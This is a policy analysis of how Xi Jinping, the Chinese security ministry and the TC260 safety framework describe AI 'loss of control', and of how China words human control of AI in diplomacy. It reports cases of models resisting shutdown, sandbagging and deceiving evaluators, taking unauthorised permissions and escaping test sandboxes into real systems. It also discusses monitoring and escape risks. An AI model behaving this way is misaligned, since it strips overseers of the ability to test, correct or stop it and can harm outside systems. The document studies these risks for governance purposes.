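The Politburo, the small group at the top of the Communist Party, hears a lecture from an outside expert roughly every six weeks, and Xi then gives a speech. The session of April 25, 2025 was the second on AI, after one in October 2018. According to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), Xi told the members that AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges" as well as opportunities. He asked for laws, ethical standards and systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks early and respond to emergencies.

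None of those risks appear in Xinhua's summary. *Kekong* appears in both its safety sense and its domestic sense, a few paragraphs apart. Xi wanted AI to be safe, reliable and controllable, and he also wanted "autonomously controllable" hardware and software.

The session of January 30, 2026 was about "future industries", which include quantum technology, biomanufacturing, fusion energy, brain-computer interfaces, 6G networks and AI with a physical body. Xinhua's summary the next day reported only that officials should "guard against related risks". On June 1, Qiushi (2026), the party's main theory journal, printed the full speech. In it, Xi asks for the same monitoring, warning and emergency systems as in 2025, to deal with new kinds of risk such as technical loss of control (技术失控), ethical lapses and misuse of data.

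Anyone who relied on the January summary would have missed the phrase for four months. Outsiders have only a summary of the 2025 session, and it may have similar omissions.

Xi's speech covered many industries, so "technical loss of control" could refer to an engineered microbe as easily as to a robot. But the lecturer that day was Yu Xiaohui of the think tank CAICT, whose January 2026 report used the same four characters to warn about AI. The two words are common, and Xi's speechwriters probably had a draft before the lecture, so the match is only a hint about where the phrase came from.

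On July 8, Xi told the country's scientists that the "double-edged sword" effect of AI and other frontier technologies was increasingly evident. *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026), by the consultancy Trivium China, describes a change of tone from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong".

### The speech in Shanghai

Nine days later Xi opened the World AI Conference, his first appearance there in person. Most of what Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, told the audience concerned economic growth, help for developing countries and the founding of WAICO. Near the start came four questions. Translated closely from the Chinese, they are:

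- When machines begin to think, how should people get along with them?
- When algorithms take part in decisions, how can people ensure *anquan*?
- When technology challenges ethics, how can governance keep up?
- When the divide keeps widening, how can everyone benefit?

The official English version translates the first as "How to get along with thinking machines?", which drops the "when" and makes the machines' thinking sound like a settled fact. The translation of the third changes more, replacing the possibility Xi raises in Chinese that governance will fall behind with a reference to "adaptive governance".

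Xi did not answer the first question directly. In an interview in People's Daily (2026) the following week, the academic Zhu Konglin called it the root question, because AI is turning from a tool that waits for instructions into a machine that makes decisions, sometimes by a logic people cannot fully predict. This sounds close to the concerns of alignment researchers, but Zhu said that AI itself is neither good nor evil and that the risk comes from how people and AI interact. The problems Zhu listed were fear of being replaced, unclear responsibility and a widening digital divide.

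Xi addressed human control of AI in the second of four proposals. He said AI should be a "trusted tool for humanity". He called on countries to take its "inherent and secondary risks" seriously, set up laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, prevent misuse, and "ensure that AI is always under human control".

Suppose a bank's AI agent starts opening accounts that nobody requested. Monitoring would detect the accounts, an early warning would alert other banks that use the same model, and an emergency team would cut off the agent's access. A law would set out who has to do all this and who pays for the damage. Xi gave no details of any of these systems, and they mostly deal with AI already in use. A law could also require tests before release, but Xi did not mention such tests.

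Xi's phrase "inherent and secondary" (内生和衍生) matches TC260's terms for flaws in the technology itself and for its wider effects on society. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati sees the distinction as one cue that Xi might be worried about safety flaws in the design of models. TC260's 2025 framework classed its scenario of AI vying with humanity for control as a secondary risk, so "secondary" deserves as much attention as "inherent". If Xi meant the terms as TC260 does, they cover an AI takeover, but they also cover hallucinations and electricity use, so they are weak evidence that he is worried about any particular risk.

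*Shikong* appears once, just before the closing paragraph, where the official English translation reads "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". In Chinese, Xi said that the faster AI advances, the more promptly countries must improve their measures against loss of control (越……越). Taken literally, this is a demanding standard. Three weeks earlier, China's standards administration had given drafters 18 months to finish the compulsory standard on agents, a long time at the pace Xi described.

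Immediately after the sentence on human control, Xi urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, a common Chinese complaint about American restrictions on technology. The one passage about the values of AI systems is about protecting the diversity of civilisations, not about models that pursue the wrong goals. Xi wanted humanity's common values to shape those of AI, so that AI would increase understanding between cultures.

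### Human control as human judgment

An essay in the July 15 issue of *Qiushi* took a much broader view of what people might lose to AI. Its title translates as "Let technology always be a tool of humans", and it is signed Wen Ping (文平), a pen name used for commentaries. It appears to be the essay that Arcesati dates to the day before Xi's speech.

Wen Ping asks whether people will give up their own judgment and submit to whatever an algorithm produces, and whether human work will shrink to labelling data and tuning processes. Wen Ping sees a "deeper danger" in AI deciding how to distribute information, resources and opportunities while ordinary people can't understand or question it. People would then stop being the masters of technology and become "data nodes".

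Wen Ping's standard is far from the international definition. For example, a system that sorts job applications may work exactly as its designers intended, and the employer can switch it off at any time. But applicants still cannot find out why it rejected them, and recruiters may have stopped reading applications themselves. By Wen Ping's standard, people have lost something essential, while Bengio and colleagues would see at most the beginnings of passive loss of control.

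Much of the essay is philosophy. Wen Ping cites Marx's view of machines as extensions of human powers, which should never come to dominate people. Wen Ping also quotes Confucius's remark that a gentleman "is not a vessel", taking it to mean that a person should not be limited to one function as a utensil is. Wen Ping blames people who idolize algorithms, and traces this habit to Western thinking about efficiency.

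The remedies are more conventional: ethics reviews from research to use, accountability for companies, better public understanding of AI, and laws on data collection, algorithmic decisions and model evaluation. Evaluating models could in principle expose a deceptive one, but Wen Ping never describes a system that deceives or resists anyone, and does not use the word *shikong*.

The essay carries some authority because the party's theory journal printed it and it quotes Xi's July 8 speech as guidance. But it is a commentary written under a pen name before the Shanghai speech, so it cannot establish what Xi meant by "human control" there. Xi and Wen Ping may have had different problems in mind.

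### Chen Yixin and the American models

Chen Yixin is the Minister of State Security, in charge of China's intelligence service and secret police. In September 2026 Chen published an article on AI in a CAC magazine. The article lists six main risks, starting with politics. Chen wrote that hostile forces were using generative AI to fabricate rumours and stir up confrontation cheaply and in bulk, and that this threatened China's political, institutional and ideological security.

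Chen discussed American models under the heading of cyberattacks. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. Chen was concerned that some countries and organisations could now find software flaws quickly and in large numbers, which would put China's critical infrastructure at risk. Chen did not allege that anyone had used either model against China.

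According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), the rest of the article covers foreign spies who use AI to collect data, Chinese users who enter sensitive information into foreign AI products, foreign restrictions on technology, laws that cannot keep pace, and the use of algorithms in war. Cowhig's *2026* (2026), a blog post introducing the article to English readers, also mentions the use of AI to create weapons. Most of these dangers begin with a person, company or government doing something harmful with AI. China Daily does not describe the risk of an AI escaping its operators.

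The omission is surprising because Chen could have warned about American AI by pointing out that an American company had lost control of its own agents. In July, OpenAI agents had escaped and broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, as The Straits Times mentions in its account of Chen's article. Chen seems to have been more worried about how Americans might use models they controlled.

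One would expect this from the head of an intelligence service, and Chen had said similar things before. According to Trivium China's *China's spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026), Chen's April article in *Qiushi* listed the great-power contest over technology as one of six threats to China, together with foreign-backed subversion, coercion, separatism, terrorism and espionage. That September, China's deputy ambassador to the United Nations, Sun Lei, also focused on relations between states, urging governments to be cautious with military AI to avoid miscalculation and an arms race.

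Some of Chen's proposals could help against runaway AI anyway. One is a supervision platform to monitor AI risks and give early warning, which closely matches what Xi had asked for. A power company under attack often cannot tell at first whether the intruder in its network is a foreign spy or an escaped AI agent, so a platform that detects one has a fair chance of detecting the other. The platform would be less useful inside an AI laboratory, where a model might mislead its developers without breaking into anything.

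Chen also called for faster progress on laws covering the research, development and use of AI. The American lawyer Hengesbaugh, in *Why runaway AI development does not serve China's interests*, thinks such laws could make Chinese developers more careful. Hengesbaugh argues that the party does not tolerate activities that harm it, and guesses that a developer whose agent escaped a sandbox and stole government data would fare badly under existing or new law. Fear of punishment may well discourage carelessness, but it does less to prevent failures that developers could not foresee, and it could give them a reason to hide incidents.

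### What do the leaders mean by it?

Arcesati thinks *shikong* in Xi's speech probably refers to AI systems going wrong. The speech supports her doubts about whether China's leaders have alignment in mind, since Xi did not mention deception, resistance to shutdown or systems with goals of their own. But a head of state addressing diplomats and executives would rarely discuss these topics, so their absence is weak evidence of what Xi has heard in private.

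Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group argues that Chinese officials treated the safety of large general-purpose models as a distant problem while those models lagged behind American ones, and that they are taking it more seriously as the gap closes. Lu bases this mainly on where safety appears in leaders' remarks. It used to come at the end, or in a brief list with other topics. Xi's texts fit this pattern. Risk appears in the second-to-last paragraph of the April 2025 summary and in the last of the five points in the January 2026 speech, but in the second of the four proposals in Shanghai.

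The cause of the shift is harder to establish. Lu allows that it may be opportunistic, since Chinese companies want to sell AI abroad and more than 200 AI researchers and former heads of state had signed a call for international red lines. The January speech is some evidence against a purely diplomatic motive, because Xi was speaking to the Politburo behind closed doors and already listed loss of control among the risks of new technology. But that passage was about future industries in general.

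Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China expected more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter rules on what companies could release. She also expected China to keep supporting open models, which Xi's first proposal encouraged, because their popularity abroad could make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. These expectations are in tension, because stricter release rules cannot affect open models that people have already downloaded.

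Events since July have supported Schaefer on the direction of policy, but not yet on its speed. The foreign ministry in August and Chen in September both called for faster work on AI laws, but no such law has followed, and testing for loss of control before a release is still voluntary. On openness, even Chen, who had good reason to stress the dangers, ended by calling for the "open sharing of achievements", though this stock phrase commits the ministry to very little.

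The evidence on Arcesati's question is mixed. Chen's article fits her doubts, since a senior official writing at length about AI risk two months after Xi's speech concentrated on enemies, spies and rumours. TC260's framework of September 2026, which took up the speech, is evidence against them because it discusses models that refused to shut down. Xi most likely adopted a broad word that experts were already using and has not chosen among its meanings. In the January speech he told officials that if they did not understand new technology they would be like the blind men feeling an elephant, and ordered them to study. They would have to turn to people such as Yu Xiaohui and the drafters at TC260 for the technical content of *shikong*.

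## The 2026 framework: loss of control as something already observed

TC260 released version 3.0 of the framework on September 14, 2026, at the opening of China Cybersecurity Week in Jinan, two months after Xi called for AI to stay under human control. In 2024 and 2025, the committee had described an AI takeover only as a possibility. Version 3.0 keeps that warning and adds accounts of models that had refused to shut down, hidden what they had done or broken into other organisations' computers.

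Agents are the main reason for the change. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the law scholar Wen Yuheng explains that large models have moved from answering questions to performing tasks on their own. In the Chinese text of the interview, published by 杭州网, Wen dates this shift to the end of 2025. Version 3.0 has separate headings for agents and for AI with a physical body, such as robots. Wen calls this a structural change in governance, because an agent's actions on a network can now affect the physical world.

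### Recursive self-improvement

The framework's boldest claim is in the preface, where TC260 states as fact that AI has already shown (已显现出) a self-accelerating trend, in which models and algorithms learn and optimise on their own and improve themselves recursively. The committee leaves loss of control as an open question, writing that people need to watch whether the speed and direction of this progress will exceed what humans can foresee and control.

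Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which an AI system helps build its successor, for example by writing training code or grading practice answers. The successor is better at this work and helps build the next system. If each round takes less time than the one before, progress speeds up.

Speed and direction are separate problems. A safety team that needs three months to test a model will fall behind if a new model arrives every month, even if all the models are well behaved. Direction can go wrong at any speed. For example, if a model that favors flattering answers grades the answers used to train its successor, the successor may flatter people more, and the next one more still, although nobody chose this.

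The preface gives no figures or examples to support the claim, and a risk described elsewhere in the document could work against it. In its discussion of data risks, TC260 warns that mixing poorly screened synthetic data into training may cause errors to build up and make the model worse. Whether training on AI output improves or degrades a model presumably depends on how well that output is checked, and the committee does not explain why it expects improvement.

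The trend may be less visible in China than in the United States. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who argues that China is further along in recursive self-improvement than many people in the West realise. One reason they overlook it is that Chinese researchers use different terms for it. If Qian is right, TC260's drafters may have had in mind work in China as well as in American laboratories.

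Steady acceleration is more useful for a regulator to know about than the sudden "leap" in intelligence described in the 2025 version. A government could track acceleration by asking companies how much of their research is done by AI and how quickly each new model follows the last, though the preface does not include such a request.

### Human survival and catastrophic risk in the principles

The framework still favors development. In the introduction to its principles, TC260 calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority" (第一要务). The same paragraph asks for active research into shared rules for dealing with catastrophic AI risks (灾难性风险). TC260 doesn't define "catastrophic" or say who should agree to the rules, and researching rules is a smaller commitment than adopting them. But TC260 works under China's main internet regulator, and it was now asking for something similar to the agreement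 on risks and red lines that the China AI Safety and Development Association had called for in Paris 19 months earlier.

In the first principle, TC260 calls for timely action against risks to the public's lawful rights, the public interest, national security, and "human survival and development" (人类生存发展). The experts Hong Yanqing and Wang Yingchun had written about human survival a year earlier in their commentaries on version 2.0. Now that the principles themselves include it, it is harder to dismiss as one scholar's interpretation.

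The first principle also recommends "sandbox" supervision (沙箱), a term with two meanings in AI policy. A regulatory sandbox is a legal arrangement that lets a company try out a product under supervision, with some tolerance for mistakes. A technical sandbox is a closed computer environment meant to isolate a program from everything else. TC260 means a regulatory sandbox here, but a few pages later it describes models escaping from technical ones.

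The heading of the fifth principle, "Ensuring trustworthy application and preventing loss of control" in the official English, is the same in Chinese as it was in 2025. In the text under it, TC260 now gives agents' behavioural loss of control (智能体行为失控) as an example of the "prominent risks" that need stronger prevention. A CAC official had used the phrase 行为失控 in May to explain the agencies' guidelines on agents. The principle then repeats most of Xi's July proposal, including laws, monitoring, early warning, emergency response and AI that is always under human control.

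The example makes the meaning of *shikong* much narrower than in 2025, when the heading could have referred to a chatbot's mistakes or a robot's faulty arm. An agent whose behaviour is out of control has at least done something on its own that people did not want. An attacker might still be the cause, so the phrase covers a hijacked agent as well as one that ignores its operator.

### "Behaviour deviating from expectations"

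Item 2.1.1(d) is the clearest description of misaligned AI in any version of the framework. Under the mild heading "behaviour deviating from expectations" (行为偏离预期), TC260 writes that, to complete a task or reach a goal, a model may break rules, obtain system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and get around safety protections. It may even (甚至) deceive the people evaluating it, hide its real abilities or refuse users' instructions.

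The 2024 and 2025 scenarios described AI becoming self-aware and seeking power, but gave no reason for it. The 2026 framework explains this behaviour as the model's attempt to finish its work. Suppose a company asks an agent to make a slow website faster. The agent finds that the site needs more computing power, discovers an administrator's password in an old file and uses it to order ten more servers without permission.

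The 2026 wording removes the main obstacle to testing in the earlier version. There is no agreed test for machine self-awareness, but anyone with good records can check whether an agent used a password without permission. The new item omits self-awareness, self-replication and the search for external power. Omitting the first and last matters little for testing. Omitting self-replication is stranger, because Chinese researchers at Fudan University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory had already tested for it.

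The behaviours on the list could also defeat the one-click control and final human authority that TC260 proposed in 2025. If a model hides its abilities during testing, a regulator using the grading scheme may grade its risk too low and require weaker safeguards than it needs.

"Refusing users' instructions" is the weakest entry because it covers good behaviour as well as bad. A model that declines to write a virus has refused its user, and TC260 itself requires chatbots to refuse such requests. A tester would have to separate refusals the developer intended from those that take control away from the people responsible for the system. The entry does not draw this distinction, although its examples make the intended meaning fairly clear.

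The framework lists the item as an inherent risk under "model safety", after hallucinations, unreliable safety mechanisms and attacks that feed a model malicious instructions. TC260 gives part of the cause in the entry on safety mechanisms, where it writes that insufficient safety alignment (安全对齐) during training leaves models unable to internalise safety rules. In July, Rebecca Arcesati had doubted whether China's leaders were concerned about alignment as foreign researchers understand it. TC260's drafters evidently are concerned about it, at least in this passage, though they rank several levels below the leaders she meant.

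According to the same entry, neither closed nor open models solve the problem. The manufacturer alone designs the safety mechanisms of closed models, and outsiders find them hard to audit. With open models, users can weaken or remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot update every copy.

### The incidents in the first box

TC260 gives its evidence in a box below the item. It attributes the incidents to "industry reports" without naming a company, model or date, and some are easier to identify than others.

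The case of the disabled shutdown script is probably based on Palisade Research's test of OpenAI's o3, which it closely resembles, although other researchers have run similar tests. The think tank CAICT had described the Palisade test to Chinese companies in January. In the box, the AI refuses a user's order to close a service, which makes the case sound more like everyday use than an experiment.

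**Behaving differently under test.** Some models detected that they were being evaluated, then deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done to get a more favourable result. Performing worse can help when the test is for a dangerous ability, since a model that seems bad at hacking may face fewer restrictions. Several laboratories have reported this behaviour, so it can't be reliably matched to a single incident.

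To raise their test scores, models exploited weaknesses or configuration errors in the test environment, escaped isolation and entered real systems outside. This matches the best-known AI incident of 2026, in which an OpenAI agent broke out of its evaluation environment in July and into Hugging Face's systems. Thorbecke says the incident started that year's debate about agent safety.

On September 21, the United Nations' scientific panel on AI published its first thematic brief, which covered the OpenAI incident. According to 青州广电's *面对AI“越界” 各国如何携手守住边界？* (2026), a local Chinese broadcaster's account of the brief, the agent got around its restrictions during cybersecurity training and intruded into another company's systems. It also broke its isolation, deceived evaluators and tried to hide its cheating. The brief appeared a week after the framework, so TC260 cannot have used it. But item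 2.1.1(d) also lists deceiving evaluators and bypassing protections, and "cheating" fits the box's explanation that the models acted to get better scores.

The box mentions weaknesses and configuration errors together, which blurs an important difference. An agent that breaks out of a closed environment and hides the fact has worked against its testers. But suppose testers tell an agent that everything is simulated, without realising that the environment is connected to the internet. If the agent then attacks a real computer, it has made a bad mistake, and some of the blame belongs to whoever left the environment connected. Better isolation would help in both cases, but only the first clearly involves deception.

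Chinese readers could have known about such incidents before September. In *AI 智能体失控风险*, published in the Economic Observer newspaper on August 21, 方 (2026) discussed a test record that Anthropic published in April and the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July. 方 described agents leaving their sandboxes and reaching the real internet, and used *shikong* in the title for this risk. TC260's box describes much the same behaviour without using the word, and may draw on both companies' incidents.

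A Chinese model has done something similar. Thorbecke, citing the US-based Frontier Security, reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 exploited a sandbox loophole during cybersecurity testing.

TC260 does not blame any country in the box, though it could have presented runaway agents as an American problem. Elsewhere in the risk list it complains about "certain countries" cutting off supplies, and the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named two American models as cyber threats in an article the same month. Leaving out the names made the box apply equally to Chinese developers, but it also made the evidence harder to check, because an engineer who wanted to reproduce the shutdown test would have to work out which report the committee meant.

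None of these accounts describes loss of control in the international sense, meaning one that was permanent or enormously costly to reverse, though the OpenAI agent appears to have had some of the capability, propensity and access that Bengio and colleagues require. TC260's conclusion is suitably limited. It says that such behaviour may cause safety constraints to fail, let models avoid human intervention and lead to abuse of system permissions, and that it poses new challenges for controllability, interruptibility and safety evaluation.

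### Cyberattacks that nobody ordered

Item 2.2.3(c), listed among the risks of AI's use, describes a related danger. TC260 writes that an agent pursuing a legitimate goal may break the rules, spontaneously form an intention to launch a cyberattack (自发生成网络攻击意图) and carry it out. In serious cases, this could cause large-scale cyber incidents without warning.

The two items before it concern human attackers. The first is that AI lets people with little skill launch complex attacks by typing instructions in ordinary language, and the second is that defences based on fixed rules may stop working against attacks that adapt. A government can respond to both partly by finding and punishing the attacker. But when an agent with a legitimate task attacks by itself, there may be no hostile person to find, and the agent's owner may not have expected the attack either.

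In the second box, TC260 explains how this could happen. Models have become better at reasoning about code and planning over many steps, and people have given agents permission to use networks, run programs and handle files. TC260 writes that faulty reasoning can turn directly into real actions if the limits on the model's behaviour, the isolation of its environment and the monitoring are all inadequate.

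A chatbot's mistake usually affects only the text it produces, but an agent's mistake can affect other systems. For example, an agent given the legitimate task of collecting prices from a supplier's website might find that the page requires a login, reason that the data must be available somewhere, discover a flaw in the site and use it to enter the database. A guardrail in the model could stop the agent at the login page, and a restricted network connection or an alert employee could stop it later.

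As evidence, TC260 refers to research and tests in which advanced models repeatedly completed multi-step simulated cyberattacks, broke out of test environments and connected to outside networks. Breaking out of a test environment is stronger evidence of loss of control than completing a simulated attack, provided that nobody asked the model to do so. Completing an attack shows skill, but in many tests the model is following instructions.

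The item does not fit its class well, because TC260 defines application risks as misuse, abuse and malicious use, none of which describes a person who gives an agent an ordinary task. The break-in at Hugging Face would fit both this item and 2.1.1(d). One practical argument for listing the risk twice is that model developers and network defenders can each look in their own part of the document.

The section on agents is more conventional. TC260 divides their risks into identity and permissions, reasoning and planning, tool use, and memory. In the first category, an agent exceeds its authority because someone managed its permissions badly or stole its credentials. Security departments are much more familiar with that problem than with the one in item 2.1.1(d), where the model takes the permissions for itself. The planning entry is a little closer to item 2.1.1(d) because it includes agents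 that misunderstand what people want or drift from the intended path, but the causes it lists are design limits, changing conditions and outside interference.

### The future scenario remains

TC260 moved only part of loss of control into the technical category. It now treats models that deceive evaluators or take permissions as an inherent risk. In the introduction to its risk classes, however, it still describes "breaking away from human control" (脱离人类控制) as a derivative risk that AI may even produce, alongside effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics.

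The introduction doesn't connect the two, though the connection seems obvious. A model that hides its abilities today could become uncontrollable once it is more capable and has more access. If one team in a company handles inherent risks and another handles derivative ones, each may assume the other is watching for this.

Page counts give a rough idea of TC260's priorities. Of the 48 pages of Chinese text, about two cover derivative risks (section 2.3) and about one covers the technical countermeasures against them (section 3.3). Appendix 2, a risk management framework for agents, takes up nine pages, and the principles for trustworthy AI in Appendix 3 take up about two. TC260 clearly put more work into agents that companies already sell than into the technical response to society-wide effects, though a short section can still contain a strong demand.

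State media also emphasised the practical parts. According to 央广网, companies should build safety into every stage of a product's life, from design and development to launch, operation and withdrawal. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies described tests whose content and scope change as the technology does, with emergency tests when necessary. Changing the tests is sensible if models can recognise evaluations, because a model is more likely to recognise a test that never changes.

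Tang Ning of a Chinese cybersecurity industry alliance suggested that industry bodies could collect cases and notify companies of incidents. This would help fill the gap left by TC260's first box, which doesn't name the reports it refers to.

In a fuller text of Wen's interview, published by the Chinese-language news site 华侨网, the interviewer told Wen that the framework sets red lines for people who download and use open models. Wen answered with the general rule that safety measures should tighten as risk rises and loosen as it falls. Red lines for users can deter misuse, but they do little about a model that misbehaves even when used carefully. The developer has to find that kind of fault before releasing the model.

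### The three versions compared, and what changes for developers

| | 2024 (1.0) | 2025 (2.0) | 2026 (3.0) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wording of the scenario | AI acquires resources, replicates itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power and competes with humans for control | The same steps after a sudden leap in intelligence | Models take permissions and resources, deceive evaluators, hide abilities and refuse instructions; AI may also break away from human control |
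| Place in the risk classes | Application risk, under ethics | Derivative risk | Inherent risk for the models' behaviour, application risk for autonomous cyberattacks, derivative risk for escape from human control |
| Tense | Future, "not ruled out" | Future, "not ruled out" | "May" in the risk items, but past events in the boxes |
| Evidence cited | None | None with the scenario; the preface mentions progress "beyond expectation" | Unnamed reports and tests of models resisting shutdown, hiding their actions and entering real systems |
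| Main measures | Emergency controls in key sectors; a general call for alignment | Human control at critical stages, circuit breakers, one-click control and value alignment | Laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response; a risk management framework for agents; principles for trustworthy AI |

The change matters to developers first because it makes loss of control their problem. A company could read the 2024 sentence as a matter for philosophers or the government, since no single product causes an upheaval in the social order. But a tendency to deceive evaluators is a fault in a particular model, and the company that trained the model is best placed to find and correct it.

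Developers also need to look for loss of control during testing, because the harm at Hugging Face began during an evaluation, before any customer was involved. Before running a capable agent, a developer that takes item 2.1.1(d) seriously would confirm that its test environment has no route to the internet, keep the activity records where the agent cannot edit them, and place the off switch outside the agent's reach. These are ordinary security precautions, and a small company can afford most of them.

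Testing the model itself is harder. A developer can count how often an agent ignores a stop command, but a low count means little if the agent behaves better when it notices the test. TC260 says such behaviour calls into question the effectiveness of safety evaluation, among other things. The developer would have to disguise some tests as routine work and compare the results with what the agent does in actual use.

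Grouping this behaviour with hallucinations could lead developers to tolerate it at a low rate. Companies sell models that hallucinate, because users can tolerate and correct some false answers. Item 2.1.1(d) sets no acceptable rate of unauthorised access, but a developer that applied the same thinking to it might be pleased to reduce such access to 1% of tasks. For an agent that performs thousands of tasks a day, that would still mean dozens of intrusions.

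A DeepSeek paper, co-written by the company's founder Liang Wenfeng, calls agents' behaviour "untrustworthy". This and Kimi K3's escape make it hard to accept the view of some in the Chinese industry that the problem has not reached them yet. Thorbecke reports that Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the kind of risk that American companies were debating, and suggested that Chinese developers might need to speed up before they could "also feel the risks". According to the headline of a May 2026 risk monitoring report in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated.

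Version 3.0 is voluntary, like the earlier versions, so none of this obliges a developer to act. It would most likely gain legal force through the compulsory standard on agents due at the end of 2027. The standard's drafters already plan to address loss of control over permissions, and they could also draw on the longer list in item 2.1.1(d), which includes deception and hidden abilities.

The framework could matter sooner if there is an incident. Wen expects regulators to use it as a yardstick, and TC260 has now described models that break out of test environments and enter other companies' systems. So a Chinese developer whose agent did the same would struggle to persuade the CAC that nobody could have foreseen it.

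## How the wording is used in international dialogue

TC260 and the CAC can choose their own words for the danger of losing control. When Chinese officials want other governments to sign, they need wording that everyone accepts, and the meaning of "control" has shifted with the signatories. These are the main versions so far:

| Date | Text or meeting | Wording on control | Who agreed to it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
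| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | Developers should "ensure that AI always remains under human control" | China alone |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union |
| March 2024 | Beijing red lines | No AI should copy or improve itself without "explicit human approval and assistance" | Individual scientists, Chinese and foreign |
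| November 2024 | Lima summit | Humans keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Joe Biden and Xi Jinping |
| July 2025 | Global AI Governance Action Plan | AI should be "safe and controllable" (安全可控) | China alone |
| September 2026 | Washington summit | A dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a channel for "incidents" | The Chinese and American governments |
| November 2026 | Shenzhen summit | Humans take part in military decisions that use AI | Donald Trump and Xi, according to the US Treasury Secretary |

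The Bletchley Declaration is the only entry in which both governments express concern that AI might not do what people intend. Their later agreements either are about weapons or do not specify what might go wrong.

### The two texts of 2023

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 at a Beijing forum on the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. The initiative's sentence on human control addresses organisations that research and develop AI. It also calls on them to make their systems more explainable and predictable, and to build technology that others can review, monitor and trace. Control here is an engineering task, which is closer to the technical sense of the term than to the party's concern with political content.

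Xi's demand in July 2026 that AI always be under human control therefore repeated wording that China had introduced into its diplomacy almost three years earlier. The new element in the speech was the term *shikong* (loss of control). Both the 2023 initiative and Xi's speech in Shanghai also opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' development of AI. A foreign government that welcomes the call for human control is likely to hear the objection to such groups in the same meeting.

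Two weeks after the initiative, China joined the United States, Britain and others in signing the Bletchley Declaration. The declaration warns of substantial risks from intentional misuse and from the "issues of control" quoted in the table, which arise partly because nobody fully understands what advanced models can do. It lists misuse and control separately, a distinction that TC260 blurred in 2025 when it wrote of "loss of control" over weapons knowledge.

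The Bletchley phrase is still broad enough to cover both Li Qiang's wide definition of loss of control and the narrow international one, because an AI model that misunderstands a request has failed to follow human intent. This breadth probably made the declaration easier to sign. The signatories also took on few obligations. They promised to identify risks together and develop policies, but did not commit to any test or limit.

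### The scientists' red lines

Scientists could be more specific because they weren't speaking for governments. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together leading Chinese and Western researchers. At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, participants including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao agreed on five red lines for AI systems: copying or improving themselves without approval, seeking undue power, helping people build weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious cyberattacks on their own, and deceiving their designers or regulators about any of these.

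The weapons line is mainly about human criminals, but the other four describe an AI system acting on its own. Testers can look for most of these behaviors. For example, the Shanghai AI Laboratory's replication test measured something close to the first.

The self-improvement line has become harder to apply since 2024. The scientists meant it to cover AI that creates new systems as capable as itself, as well as AI that makes exact copies of itself. TC260 now writes that AI has begun to improve itself recursively. If an AI agent writes the code for a training run, chooses the data and grades the results, and an engineer approves the whole plan in five minutes, the company can argue that it has not crossed the line because the engineer gave explicit approval. The scientists presumably had more careful approval in mind.

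The deception line is very close to what TC260 wrote two and a half years later about models that deceive evaluators and hide their abilities, so Chinese and Western specialists can describe this particular problem in nearly the same words. TC260's drafters didn't necessarily copy the line, since by then they also had test results to draw on.

Participants met again in Venice in September 2024 and warned that "loss of human control or malicious use" could be catastrophic for all of humanity. In Shanghai in July 2025, they called for red lines that countries could verify. None of these statements binds a government, but they matter because several of the Chinese signatories also advise the state or lead the China AI Safety and Development Association.

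### China outside the first network, and WAICO

In November 2024, government AI safety institutes held the first meeting of their international network in San Francisco. The members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China was not a member and had no designated institute to send, since the association did not launch until three months later. The network was meant for technical work such as joint testing, which would require officials to decide what counts as a model escaping control. China therefore missed the early part of that discussion.

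China's next proposals were broader. China released the Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference (WAIC) in July 2025, with 13 points on subjects from computing infrastructure to energy use. On safety, the plan calls for a system of risk testing and for countries to share information on threats and build emergency responses. These measures would be useful against a runaway agent as well as against fraud or faulty software. The plan's general principles include "safe and controllable", where "controllable" is the ambiguous word *kekong*.

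A year later, Chinese agencies released two more documents for foreign readers around the time of the same conference. Johanna Costigan describes both in DigiChina's forum. One is an action plan on AI development from the economic planning agency, which includes a passage on scientific public goods for the Global South. The other is a CAC initiative on the global governance of AI agents, which has a section on "respecting diverse governance models".

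Diversity in rules is easy to accept where each country lives with the results of its own, as with labels on AI-generated videos. It is harder to accept for agents, because an agent developed under loose rules in one country can break into a computer in another. Governments would need at least a few common requirements, for example that an operator can stop an agent and find out what it did. In smaller sessions at the conference, Samm Sacks heard related questions about whether agents from different countries could work together and which technical standards should apply.

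The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is the most ambitious of China's projects. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on July 16, 2026, the day before Xi's speech. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended. In Asia Society's conference report, Alvin Wang Graylin describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai, whose founders invoke the principles of the UN Charter. The reported founders include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Serbia, Brazil and Cuba, but no major Western democracy.

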